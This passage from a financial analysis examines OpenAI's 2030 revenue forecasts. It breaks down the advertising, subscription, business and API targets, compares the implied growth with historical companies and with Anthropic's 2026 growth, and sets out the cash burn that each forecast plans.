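| Total | $125 billion | $145 billion |

OpenAI lowered its forecast for API revenue in September, but in February it raised the 2030 figure to $47.5 billion, nearly twice the September amount. Even Salis's figure of $40 billion would be a 60% increase. The reports don't explain the reversal. Some of the increase may be agent revenue now counted as API revenue, but OpenAI may also have seen much stronger demand from developers.

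In spring 2025, OpenAI expected agents to be a main source of growth and bring in nearly a quarter of its 2029 revenue. SoftBank planned to spend $3 billion a year on them. Agents no longer have their own line in the forecast, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI still expects that revenue.

Frequent changes like these are normal for a young company, and OpenAI had reason to shift its forecasts toward products that were selling. Subscriptions were selling well when it raised its forecast for them in September. But when it raised its advertising forecast in February, it had barely begun to test ads and had almost no sales to learn from. Each increase in the 2030 forecast relied on a different product, so success with subscriptions is little evidence about advertising. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) gives only totals from the Financial Times report, so it doesn't show which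 product accounts for the next increase, to $350 billion.

### What others think of the advertising forecast

Advertising revenue of $102 billion in 2030 would make OpenAI one of the largest advertising companies in the world. The target is about a third of the $294.69 billion of advertising Google sold in 2025 and half of Meta's $196.18 billion, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*. One reason OpenAI might get there, according to Axios, is that people often tell a chatbot what they want, while Google and Meta have to infer much of it.

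Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, doubted that anyone could take forecasts for 2030 seriously and suggested that OpenAI stop giving them to investors. He thought even $2.4 billion in 2026 was ambitious for a business that had begun testing ads in February. A week later the publication's research staff also saw "significant hurdles" to the targets for 2026 and 2027, in an analysis that The Information titled *Can OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Ambitions Add Up?*

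Outside estimates of OpenAI's ad revenue in 2030 differ widely. Emarketer's *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target* implies about $10 billion, but covers only the United States, OpenAI's largest market. Securities analysts at New Street Research projected more than $100 billion, which MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) called "remarkably bullish."

TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) cites the same Emarketer research but gives a much lower number, $5.41 billion in worldwide ad revenue for the whole AI industry in 2030. That can't be right if ChatGPT alone earns about $10 billion in the United States. TechSpot also applies the 90% shortfall to OpenAI's 2026 target, which would mean only $250 million that year. But OpenAI's advertising was already running at an annualized $2 billion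 before the holiday shopping season, according to Friar's remarks in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

Emarketer's own estimate is more useful for judging the revision. If OpenAI earned $10 billion from advertising in the United States in 2030 and another $10 billion elsewhere, and the rest of the February forecast held, its total revenue would be about $200 billion, the same as in the September 2025 forecast.

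## Testing the customer numbers and prices the forecast needs

A revenue forecast implies a number of customers and an average price. OpenAI's user targets for 2030 have leaked along with its revenue forecast, so dividing the revenue by the number of users gives the average price it needs, which a reader can compare with what it charges now.

The same calculation gives a plausible result for 2025. OpenAI expected about $10 billion from ChatGPT that year, of which businesses presumably supplied about $2 billion. Dividing the other $8 billion by the 35 million people who were paying in July gives $229 each, or $19 a month, close to the $20 monthly price of the Plus plan that most of them had.

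### Weekly and paying users

OpenAI usually measures its audience by weekly users, the people who use ChatGPT at least once in a week, whether or not they pay. In July 2025 about 5% of them paid, according to DealStreetAsia's *OpenAI expects to get 220m paying ChatGPT users by 2030*, a Reuters story from November 2025. OpenAI then expected 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users to pay in 2030, or about 220 million people. The February 2026 forecast raises the 2030 figures to 2.75 billion weekly users and, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026), 306 million consumer subscribers. The Shopifreaks article gives the same $284 billion of total revenue.

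| | Weekly users | Paying users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 700 million | 35 million consumers | 5% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million consumers, 9 million business users | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million, consumers and business users together | 8.3% |
| 2030, as projected in November 2025 | 2.6 billion | 220 million | 8.5% |
| 2030, February 2026 forecast | 2.75 billion | 306 million consumers | 11% |

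The February 2026 counts are OpenAI's own, as reported by Search Engine Land. The December counts come from *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the actual counts are minimums, such as "more than 900 million".

OpenAI has a mixed record on user targets. It wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had about 910 million in February 2026. The Information reported that ChatGPT was still only nearing a billion in late July, seven months after the deadline. Days later OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but that number covered all its products, according to The Yeshiva World's *OpenAI Says Its Products Now Reach More Than 1 Billion Active Users*.

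Sam Altman wrote in an internal memo early in 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by 10% a month, The Decoder reports. At that rate it would have passed 2 billion weekly users by November, but it had 1.2 billion, which works out to growth of about 3% a month. Reaching 2.75 billion by the end of 2030 requires only about 1.7% a month. The user target is ambitious but within reach, although growth will probably slow as ChatGPT approaches a third of the world's population.

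The user count may also exceed the number of people who use ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. A person who has two accounts or deletes cookies could therefore be counted twice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many duplicates the 1.2 billion includes, or whether the company still counts this way.

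The share of users who pay has risen faster than OpenAI projected in 2025. At 8.3%, it has nearly reached the 2030 target four years early, though the December count includes business users and the 2030 target may not. But the February forecast also set a target of 122 million consumer subscribers for 2026. If at least 9 million of December's 100 million paying users are business users, at most about 91 million are consumers, which is at least a quarter below that target with a month left.

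### What each subscriber would have to pay

In a memo on 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put revenue ahead of weekly users, because measures like user counts "require a second step to turn into revenue." For subscriptions, that step is charging users a price. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the memo from Bloomberg's report.

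| Subscription revenue | Paying users | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| $87 billion (September 2025 forecast for 2030) | 220 million | $33 |
| $48 billion (February 2026 forecast for 2030) | 220 million | $18 |
| $48 billion (February 2026 forecast for 2030) | 306 million | $13 |

The $87 billion comes from Deep News' *OpenAI Projects 220M Paid ChatGPT Users by 2030* (2025). It probably includes business subscriptions, in which case individuals would pay less than $33. The $48 billion is forecast consumer revenue minus advertising. Dividing it by 220 million mixes two forecasts, but shows how much less OpenAI now expects from subscriptions for the same number of people. The February forecast itself implies a price of $13.

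In October 2026, ChatGPT's Go plan cost $8 a month, Plus cost $20 and the three versions of Pro cost $100 to $500, according to CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*. An average of $33 would have required either many Pro subscribers or a more expensive Plus plan. In 2024, OpenAI planned to raise the price of the $20 plan to $44 within five years, according to company documents described in a news report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Two years later, Plus still costs $20, and the company has introduced a cheaper plan.

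The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI expected Go to grow from about 3 million subscribers to 112 million during the year, and Plus to fall by 80% to about 9 million. That leaves roughly 1 million on Pro, which costs $200 a month. Go costs about $5 a month in countries such as India. With this mix, the average subscriber would pay about $8 a month if every Go subscriber paid $5, and about $10 if every one paid $8.

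OpenAI could get from there to $13 if Plus kept its share of subscribers and between 7 million and 11 million people paid $200 for Pro. That is up from 1 million, but still less than 4% of all subscribers. Shopping commissions, if OpenAI counts them in the $48 billion, would reduce the number of Pro subscribers needed.

Zitron, in *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%*, doubts that the cheaper Go plan can replace the income from Plus. He calculates that losing 35 million Plus subscribers costs OpenAI $700 million a month, while gaining 109 million Go subscribers at $5 brings in $545 million, or $155 million less. His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every new subscriber pays the lowest price. At $8, the American price, they would bring in $872 million. Go would need an average price of $6.42 to replace the lost income, so nearly half of the new subscribers would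 have to pay $8. Zitron also suspects that OpenAI was already losing Plus subscribers when it made the projection, but OpenAI has not published subscriber numbers by plan that would settle this.

### Advertising revenue per user

OpenAI is using advertising to try to make up for the lost Plus revenue. Free users and Go subscribers see ads, while OpenAI has promised to keep Plus, Pro and its business plans ad-free. EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* compares this strategy with that of Netflix, which added a cheaper plan with ads in 2022 and gained both subscribers and revenue.

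The forecast of $102 billion in advertising revenue works out to $37 a year for each of 2.75 billion weekly users. Excluding people on ad-free plans barely changes that figure if most subscribers choose Go. Friar reported annualized ad revenue of $3 billion for late 2026, or about $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion users. To meet the forecast, revenue per user would have to grow about fifteenfold while the number of users more than doubles. If the audience stayed at 1.2 billion, OpenAI would need $85 a year in ad revenue per user.

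Google and Meta already earn more than $37 per user. At $37 each, Google would have needed almost 8 billion users, close to the world's population, to earn the $294.69 billion it made from advertising in 2025. Meta would have needed 5.3 billion to earn its $196.18 billion. Meta counted about 3.5 billion daily users of its apps in late 2025, so it earned about $56 per daily user.

But Meta counts daily users and OpenAI counts weekly ones. A weekly count is always larger because it includes people who come only once or twice a week, so the same revenue works out to less per user. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users opened it on a typical day in 2030, $37 per weekly user would be $74 per daily user, well above Meta's figure. If OpenAI earned as much per daily user as Meta, it would need about two thirds of its weekly users to open ChatGPT on a typical day to reach its target. Meta also tries to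 count a person with several accounts only once. Duplicates in OpenAI's count would make it easier to reach 2.75 billion users but harder to earn $37 from each.

A comparison with Google search is more favorable to OpenAI. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, estimated in November that people make about a fifth as many search-like queries on ChatGPT as on Google, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. A fifth of Google's advertising revenue is $59 billion, or $49 for each of ChatGPT's current users. The comparison is generous because Google's total includes YouTube ads and Fry did not explain how OpenAI counts queries. OpenAI also shows no ads next to conversations about health or politics, or to users it believes are under 18. Still, the comparison suggests that $37 is possible if advertisers come to value a ChatGPT query as much as a Google search.

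The number of advertisers is growing quickly. OpenAI first required them to spend $200,000 on a trial and has since dropped the minimum. Radar Digital reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 had used OpenAI's advertising platform, which was available in 89 countries. But reaching more countries won't by itself raise revenue per user, because most of the next 1.5 billion users probably live in places where advertisers pay less and OpenAI charges less for Go.

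### Business seats

The $70 billion forecast for business subscriptions in 2030 is 35 times their 2025 revenue of $2 billion. A company buys a seat for each employee who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI had 2 million paying business users in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and 7 million by November. If the average for the year was roughly 4.5 million, each seat brought in about $37 a month, somewhat more than the list price of a basic seat.

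OpenAI had more than 9 million business users by February 2026 and has not published a separate count since. A standard seat on the Business plan cost $25 a month in October, or $20 with annual billing. A Premium seat, which includes more use, cost $125, or $100 with annual billing. Larger organizations negotiate their own prices.

| Seats in 2030 | Needed per seat each month for $70 billion |
|---|---|
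| 9 million | $648 |
| 25 million | $233 |
| 50 million | $117 |
| 100 million | $58 |
| 233 million | $25 |
| 292 million | $20 |

OpenAI added about 7 million business users in the year to February 2026. At that pace it would have about 43 million by the end of 2030, and each would have to bring in $136 a month, more than the price of a Premium seat. At the standard price, OpenAI would need more than 230 million seats, about 25 times the number it had in February.

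Seats could sell faster than that, because people who use ChatGPT at home take it to work, as happened with Slack and Zoom, and their employers then buy it for everyone. Deep News gives the example of Arjun Pillai, the chief executive of Docket.io, who went from a $20 personal plan to a $200 one and then bought ChatGPT Business for his team. Sacra reports that more than a million organizations used OpenAI's products at the end of 2025, and The Yeshiva World reports more than 2 million businesses in July 2026. However, $70 billion a year from 2 million businesses would average $35,000 each, so either many more companies have to sign up or the typical customer has to be large.

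### Codex and charging for use

OpenAI could reach $70 billion with fewer seats through Codex, its coding product. A programmer describes a task, and Codex reads the existing code, edits it and runs tests. Business subscriptions include a limited amount of this work, and companies can buy credits for more. One employee can run several agents at once, including overnight, so a company's bill can grow without new seats.

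Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year, according to Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's coding and work products together had 20 million, Sacra reports. That figure includes ChatGPT Work, which handles office tasks, so it does not show how much Codex alone grew. If those 20 million people were OpenAI's only business customers in 2030, each would have to bring in $292 a month.

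That is a lot for a chatbot but little for a programmer's time. Sacra estimates that software developers in the United States alone earn about $240 billion a year and cites a Gartner forecast of $1.47 trillion for worldwide software spending in 2026. OpenAI's $70 billion would be less than 5% of that spending. Sacra also says the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside OpenAI were generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. This shows how much work one person can hand to agents, but OpenAI's employees presumably don't pay for Codex, so it is weak evidence of what customers will buy.

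OpenAI's current sales to businesses are better evidence. The company said in December that its annualized enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). If businesses still supplied more than half of revenue in November, as they had in August, they were paying more than $25 billion a year. Nine million standard seats at $25 a month would bring in $2.7 billion a year, and 30 million would bring in $9 billion, so most of the money must come from larger contracts or from customers who pay by use.

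OpenAI has not explained what it counts as enterprise revenue, but the API is very likely part of it. If so, the fair comparison is with the $117.5 billion in the February forecast for business subscriptions and the API combined. To reach that, enterprise revenue would have to grow to a little under five times its November level, which looks much more achievable than multiplying business subscriptions by 35.

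### Competition and price cuts

Customers who pay by use can also leave easily. Sacra writes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when one releases a better model. Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released Codex. Anthropic's total revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to Constantin, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

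OpenAI has responded by cutting prices. The Financial Times, as summarized by 鲍, reported in September that OpenAI had made large cuts to win business customers from Anthropic and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In March a standard Business seat cost $30 a month, or $25 with annual billing, according to AI Price Tracker. The annual-billing price has since fallen by $5, so it would take 292 million annually billed seats, up from 233 million, to bring in $70 billion.

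Open-weight models also put pressure on OpenAI's API revenue, because a software company can build its product on one instead of paying OpenAI. The coding company Cursor built a product on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Even if a customer stays, its option to switch limits what OpenAI can charge.

Google is OpenAI's main rival for consumers. Its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google can promote it through Android and the Chrome browser. According to Shopifreaks, MoffettNathanson analyst Michael Nathanson told The Information that most people use Gemini for free and that competing with Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be a challenge. Meta also offers a large free weekly allowance on Muse, its personal agent. Free rivals make it harder for OpenAI to raise the price of Go or persuade users to upgrade to Plus and Pro. They threaten advertising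 less directly, since free users see ads too, but OpenAI loses that ad revenue when users leave.

Price cuts do not reduce revenue if usage rises enough to offset them. API customers pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A job with 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output cost $16 on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at its launch price. In October 2026, the same job cost $1.50 on its successor, GPT-6 Luna. At that price, OpenAI has to sell more than ten times as many such jobs to earn the same revenue.

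Low prices attract use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among models, customers ran 25.6 trillion tokens through OpenAI's models in August, compared with 8.8 trillion through Anthropic's. OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not directly equal spending. A developer may send large amounts of simple work to a cheap model while paying a rival more for the difficult part.

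For OpenAI to meet the February forecast, its API revenue has to grow about 24-fold between 2025 and 2030. If the average price per token in 2030 were a tenth of what it was in 2025, OpenAI would have to sell about 240 times as many tokens as in 2025.

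## Working out the implied growth rate and comparing it with past companies

OpenAI's revenue has to grow by about 85% a year to rise from $13.1 billion in 2025 to $284 billion in 2030. The September 2025 forecast of $200 billion required about 72%. The record of past companies is evidence against both rates. The best evidence for them is recent and comes mostly from Anthropic, which grew faster in 2026 than OpenAI expected to grow in any year of either forecast.

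### The formula

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly growth that would carry one figure to another over a given number of years:

growth rate = (final revenue ÷ starting revenue)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

The September 2025 forecast of $200 billion is 15.27 times $13.1 billion. The fifth root of 15.27 is about 1.725, which means growth of about 72.5% a year. The same calculation gives 84.5% for $280 billion, 85% for $284 billion, and 93% for the September 2026 forecast of $350 billion.

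A few points more or less make a large difference after five years.

| Growth each year from 2025 | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 50% | $99 billion |
| 60% | $137 billion |
| 70% | $186 billion |
| 75% | $215 billion |
| 80% | $248 billion |
| 85% | $284 billion |
| 90% | $324 billion |

If OpenAI's revenue grows by 80% a year instead of 85%, it will fall $36 billion short of the February 2026 forecast for 2030, a gap nearly three times its 2025 revenue. At 60% a year, which would still be extraordinary for a company this size, revenue would reach less than half of the forecast.

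### Both forecasts year by year

In both forecasts, OpenAI expects revenue to roughly double in 2026 and again in 2027 and then grow more slowly, instead of growing at a steady 85% throughout.

| Year | September 2025 forecast | Growth | February 2026 forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | | $13.1 billion (actual) | |
| 2026 | $30 billion | 131% | $30 billion | 129% |
| 2027 | $60 billion | 100% | $62 billion | 107% |
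| 2028 | $100 billion | 67% | about $115 billion (estimate) | 85% |
| 2029 | $145 billion | 45% | about $185 billion (estimate) | 61% |
| 2030 | $200 billion | 38% | $284 billion | 54% |
| Total, 2026–2030 | $535 billion | | about $676 billion | |

No report gives the February forecasts for 2028 and 2029, but their total can be estimated from the $141 billion that OpenAI added to its forecasts through 2030. The forecast for 2027 rose by $2 billion and the one for 2030 by $84 billion. That leaves $55 billion for 2028 and 2029, which raises their combined revenue from $245 billion to about $300 billion. If revenue is $115 billion in 2028 and $185 billion in 2029, growth slows a little each year, though other splits are possible.

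The $141 billion is 26% of the September total of $535 billion. The Decoder reported 27%, and rounding in the yearly amounts could explain the difference.

About 99% of the increase falls in 2028 or later. The September forecast required revenue to grow 49% a year from 2027 to 2030, and the February forecast requires 66%. OpenAI had expected growth to slow to 38% by 2030. Unless it also cut its 2028 forecast below $100 billion, the February figures require revenue to grow at least 42% in 2030, adding at least $84 billion that year.

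### Why the revised years are hard to check

The two forecasts barely differ for 2026 and 2027, so the first full-year result that could favor one over the other is 2028's, which will come out in early 2029, three years after investors saw the February figures. Even that result may be weak evidence, because if the split in the table is about right, the forecasts for 2028 are only $15 billion apart, and revenue of $107 billion would fall halfway between them.

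By then OpenAI will have replaced the February forecast several times. The $350 billion figure comes from company material dated July 2026, according to 金融界, and 鲍 mentions cash flow projections from May. An investor persuaded by the 2030 figure in February 2026 may never see anyone compare it with the actual result.

Changes to forecasts for nearer years are easier to check. In the September 2026 forecast, OpenAI raised its projected 2026 revenue from $30 billion to $36 billion, and it will know within weeks whether that was right. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* reported a still higher path, though it called the figures unverified. The February revision did not change the near-term forecasts for total revenue, so early evidence on it has to come from the products behind the increase, mainly advertising, which has its own yearly targets.

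### Companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, looked for companies that had grown as fast as OpenAI planned to. It found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue within a decade. The fastest took seven years. Outside the United States it found one faster company, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

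| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average growth for a tenfold rise in that time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 58% |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 39% |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 33% |
| Walmart | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 10 | 26% |
| OpenAI, as forecast | 3 (from $13 billion) | 97% |

An average growth rate can hide large differences between years. Nvidia took eight years, but nearly all of its growth came in two years near the end, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI considers this the most hopeful precedent for OpenAI. It found only two other companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. The drug maker Gilead did so in 2014 with a new hepatitis C treatment, and the gas exporter Cheniere did so in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Both companies' sales leveled off and then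 fell over the next two years.

Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenue, so it asked three AI models, GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for examples and spot-checked the answers by hand. It left out companies that had grown mainly through mergers. The search may have missed some companies, and including them would make OpenAI's plan look less unusual. Epoch AI asked readers to send counterexamples.

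The comparison applies equally to both forecasts. In September, OpenAI expected its revenue to reach $100 billion in 2028, and it almost certainly still expected this in February. Anyone who finds that implausible should also have doubted the $200 billion forecast. The February revision adds several more years of fast growth from a much higher starting point.

Epoch AI also made a rough estimate of how much customers might pay for AI. It assumed that work people can do remotely makes up about 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy, that AI makes this work 10% more productive, and that AI sellers receive a tenth of the gain. Multiplying these gives $220 billion a year. Without its $102 billion of advertising revenue, OpenAI's February forecast is $182 billion, or 83% of that amount, which would leave little for competitors.

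Epoch AI called the inputs to its estimate speculative, and the estimate covers only the AI products of 2025 and the near future. It already looks low, because actual sales had nearly caught up with it less than a year later. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year.

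### How often companies of this size have grown this fast

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) of Morgan Stanley's Counterpoint Global investment team calculated base rates for sales growth from the records of US public companies from 1950 to 2024. They counted firm-periods, each of which is one company over one five-year stretch, so a company that stayed in the same size range for years is counted many times.

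They first calculated that OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 108% a year to rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to the forecast $145 billion in 2029. Among almost 18,900 firm-periods that began with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, average growth was 7% a year and no company came close to 108%. They then moved the start to 2025, when OpenAI expected $13 billion, and the end to 2030. The required rate fell to 72.7% because the calculation no longer included growth during 2025, when revenue more than tripled. None of the nearly 3,700 firm-periods that began with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales reached that rate, nor did any of the more than 16,400 with at least $6.5 billion.

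Something with a base rate of zero can still happen. One rule of thumb that Mauboussin and Callahan mention divides 3 by the number of cases, which gives 0.08% for 3,700 firm-periods. That is probably too low, because overlapping periods from the same company aren't independent. The 2,229 companies in the $2 billion to $5 billion group supplied about 8.5 firm-periods each. If the ratio is similar for larger companies, the 3,700 firm-periods come from about 440 companies, and the same rule gives about 0.7%, which is still very low.

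Since no company reached 72.7%, none reached 85% either. The base rate is zero for both forecasts, so these figures can't show how much less likely the higher one is.

Mauboussin and Callahan treat the base rate as a starting point and adjust it for what is known about OpenAI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 2 months, compared with 9 months for TikTok and 28 for Instagram, and revenue grew by about 250% in 2025. Both facts improve the odds, although many users pay nothing and growth usually slows as companies get larger. In a follow-up, Morgan Stanley adds that businesses built mainly on software and other intangible assets have been able to grow fast. But many disruptive technologies have appeared since 1950, and most of the companies with the fastest sales growth achieved it by buying other companies. OpenAI would grow mainly by selling more, so the record may be even less encouraging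 than it looks.

Google came close to the required rate, but from a much lower starting point. Its revenue rose from nearly $1.5 billion in 2003 to more than $21 billion in 2008, as Battelle notes, an increase of more than 70% a year. OpenAI would start from nearly nine times Google's 2003 revenue and would have to add about $271 billion in yearly sales, compared with the about $20 billion Google added in those five years.

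Base rates can also go out of date. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) reports that Microsoft took 28 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue, Amazon 18, Google 14 and ByteDance 6. OpenAI had revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, so reaching $100 billion in 2028 would take five years and continue the trend. The list shows that the fastest companies are getting faster, but it includes only companies that succeeded, whereas a base rate also counts promising companies that stalled.

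### What outside forecasters expected

Analysts at the bank HSBC projected in November 2025 that OpenAI's revenue would be just over $213 billion in 2030, or 75% growth a year. That was $13 billion more than OpenAI was forecasting at the time and $71 billion less than the February forecast. The analysts' main assumptions were that a larger share of users would pay and that AI companies would take some of the digital advertising market (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*).

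HSBC expected OpenAI to be unprofitable even in 2030 and was not trying to promote it, which makes the bank's revenue figure more credible. But the forecast was only partly independent. HSBC assumed that 44% of the world's roughly 6 billion adults would use OpenAI's products by 2030. That is about 2.6 billion people, the same number of weekly users OpenAI was projecting that month. The bank also seems to have assumed that about 10% would pay, compared with OpenAI's 8.5%. Such similar inputs naturally produce similar forecasts. If OpenAI falls well short of 2.6 billion users, HSBC's figure is probably too high as well.

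HSBC's work supports the September 2025 forecast more than the February one. The bank calculated that raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20% could add $194 billion in revenue. It offered this as a way to close a funding gap that builds up over several years, so the $194 billion is probably a total for those years, not for 2030 alone.

Outsiders have also been too cautious. In May 2025 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to be $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of it being between $11 billion and $70 billion. It thought that reaching $70 billion would require agents able to replace human workers, and that revenue might peak in 2026 if competition from Microsoft, staff departures and a shortage of data centers all held OpenAI back. You and Bye put annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, almost a year earlier than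 FutureSearch expected. FutureSearch had already withdrawn its forecast in June.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

AI companies have already grown faster than the past companies in the historical record, which is the best argument against using that record to judge OpenAI's forecast. Anthropic is the clearest example, and its figures are well documented because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026.

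| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion (implied) | 47% |
| January–March 2026 | about $4.7 billion (implied) | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the quarterly amounts from the filing. The implied quarterly amounts follow from the nine-month total of $33.24 billion and the growth rates in a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Adding first-half revenue of $1.16 billion, from *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), to second-half revenue gives about $4.6 billion for all of 2025. If Anthropic's sales in the last quarter of 2026 only match those of the third, its revenue this year will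 be about $50 billion, eleven times as much as in 2025.

None of the companies Epoch AI found with at least $10 billion in revenue grew nearly that fast in a year, though Anthropic started from less than half that amount. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (You and Bye) and $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The precedents are for full-year revenue, and Anthropic has not yet had a $100 billion year. To have one in 2027, it needs to average about a quarter more than its October pace.

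If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year through 2030, it would still have grown by an average of 71% a year over the five years from 2025. In Mauboussin and Callahan's data, only about one in a thousand companies that began with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales grew by 55% to 60% a year. A base rate from 1950 to 2024 therefore understates how fast a leading AI company can grow, at least for a short time.

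### How far Anthropic's record applies to OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to many of the same customers, so Anthropic's growth is good evidence that the demand exists, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will meet it. While Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled, from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion.

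Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with its larger rival. You and Bye allow for this by combining the two companies' annualized revenue, which rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth therefore sped up even after allowing for one company overtaking the other.

The accounts are not fully comparable. Anthropic reports sales through cloud partners gross and OpenAI reports them net, which makes Anthropic look larger. This affects Anthropic's growth rate only if the share of sales through partners changes. To annualize revenue, Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, while OpenAI multiplies all revenue from the last four weeks by 12. If usage fees make up 80% of revenue, as they did in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's method would reduce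 Anthropic's $81 billion to about $76 billion. Neither difference is nearly large enough to explain a twelvefold increase.

What the companies sell matters more. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and more than 1,900 of them had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year. This is evidence that businesses will spend heavily on AI, which is relevant to the $117.5 billion that OpenAI forecast in February for business subscriptions and the API. But it is not evidence for the $102 billion of advertising, which appears to account for most of the increase from $200 billion.

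Anthropic's record is also short. If it kept growing 47% a quarter, its revenue would more than quadruple in a year, while OpenAI needs about 17% a quarter to average 85% a year. But OpenAI has to sustain that rate for twenty quarters, and Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% in a single quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and the company warns in its filing that growth in its annualized revenue will slow, possibly by a lot.

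You and Bye offer two explanations for the 2026 figures and don't claim to know which is right. AI coding agents may have become good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025, causing a single burst of growth like the one after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold and then threefold the next year. Or each improvement in the models may open up a new market, in which case growth could stay high for as long as the models keep improving. Growth may already have begun to slow, since the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

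They also describe how growth normally slows as a technology company matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and finally to 20% or 30%. If OpenAI tripled its 2025 revenue in 2026, doubled it in 2027, and grew by 50% in 2028 and by 20% to 30% in each of the next two years, its 2030 revenue would be between $170 billion and $199 billion. That is close to the September 2025 forecast, even though it assumes a better 2026 than OpenAI expected in either forecast. To get from $118 billion in 2028 to $284 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow by 55% in both years.

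## Weighing the spending plan and the fundraising behind the forecast

In February 2026 OpenAI added $141 billion to its revenue forecasts for 2026 to 2030 and about $250 billion to its planned spending over the same years. Almost any company can forecast higher sales if it also plans to spend more on capacity, products or price cuts, so the $284 billion revenue forecast for 2030 has to be weighed against the planned spending.

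The spending figure is an estimate made by adding forecast revenue to forecast cash burn, since OpenAI pays its bills with money from customers and cash it has raised. The September 2025 forecast had $535 billion of revenue and $69 billion of burn, for a total of $604 billion. The February forecast had about $676 billion of revenue and $179 billion of burn, for a total of about $855 billion. Each extra dollar of forecast revenue came with about $1.78 of extra planned spending.

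### Cash burn in each forecast

The Decoder reproduces the cash flow that OpenAI expected for each year. A minus sign means cash burn.

| Year | Spring 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast | February 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −$8 billion | −$17 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2027 | −$20 billion | −$35 billion | −$57 billion |
| 2028 | −$11 billion | −$47 billion | −$85 billion |
| 2029 | +$12 billion | −$8 billion | −$51 billion |
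| 2030 | +$41 billion | +$38 billion | +$39 billion |
| Total | +$14 billion | −$69 billion | −$179 billion |

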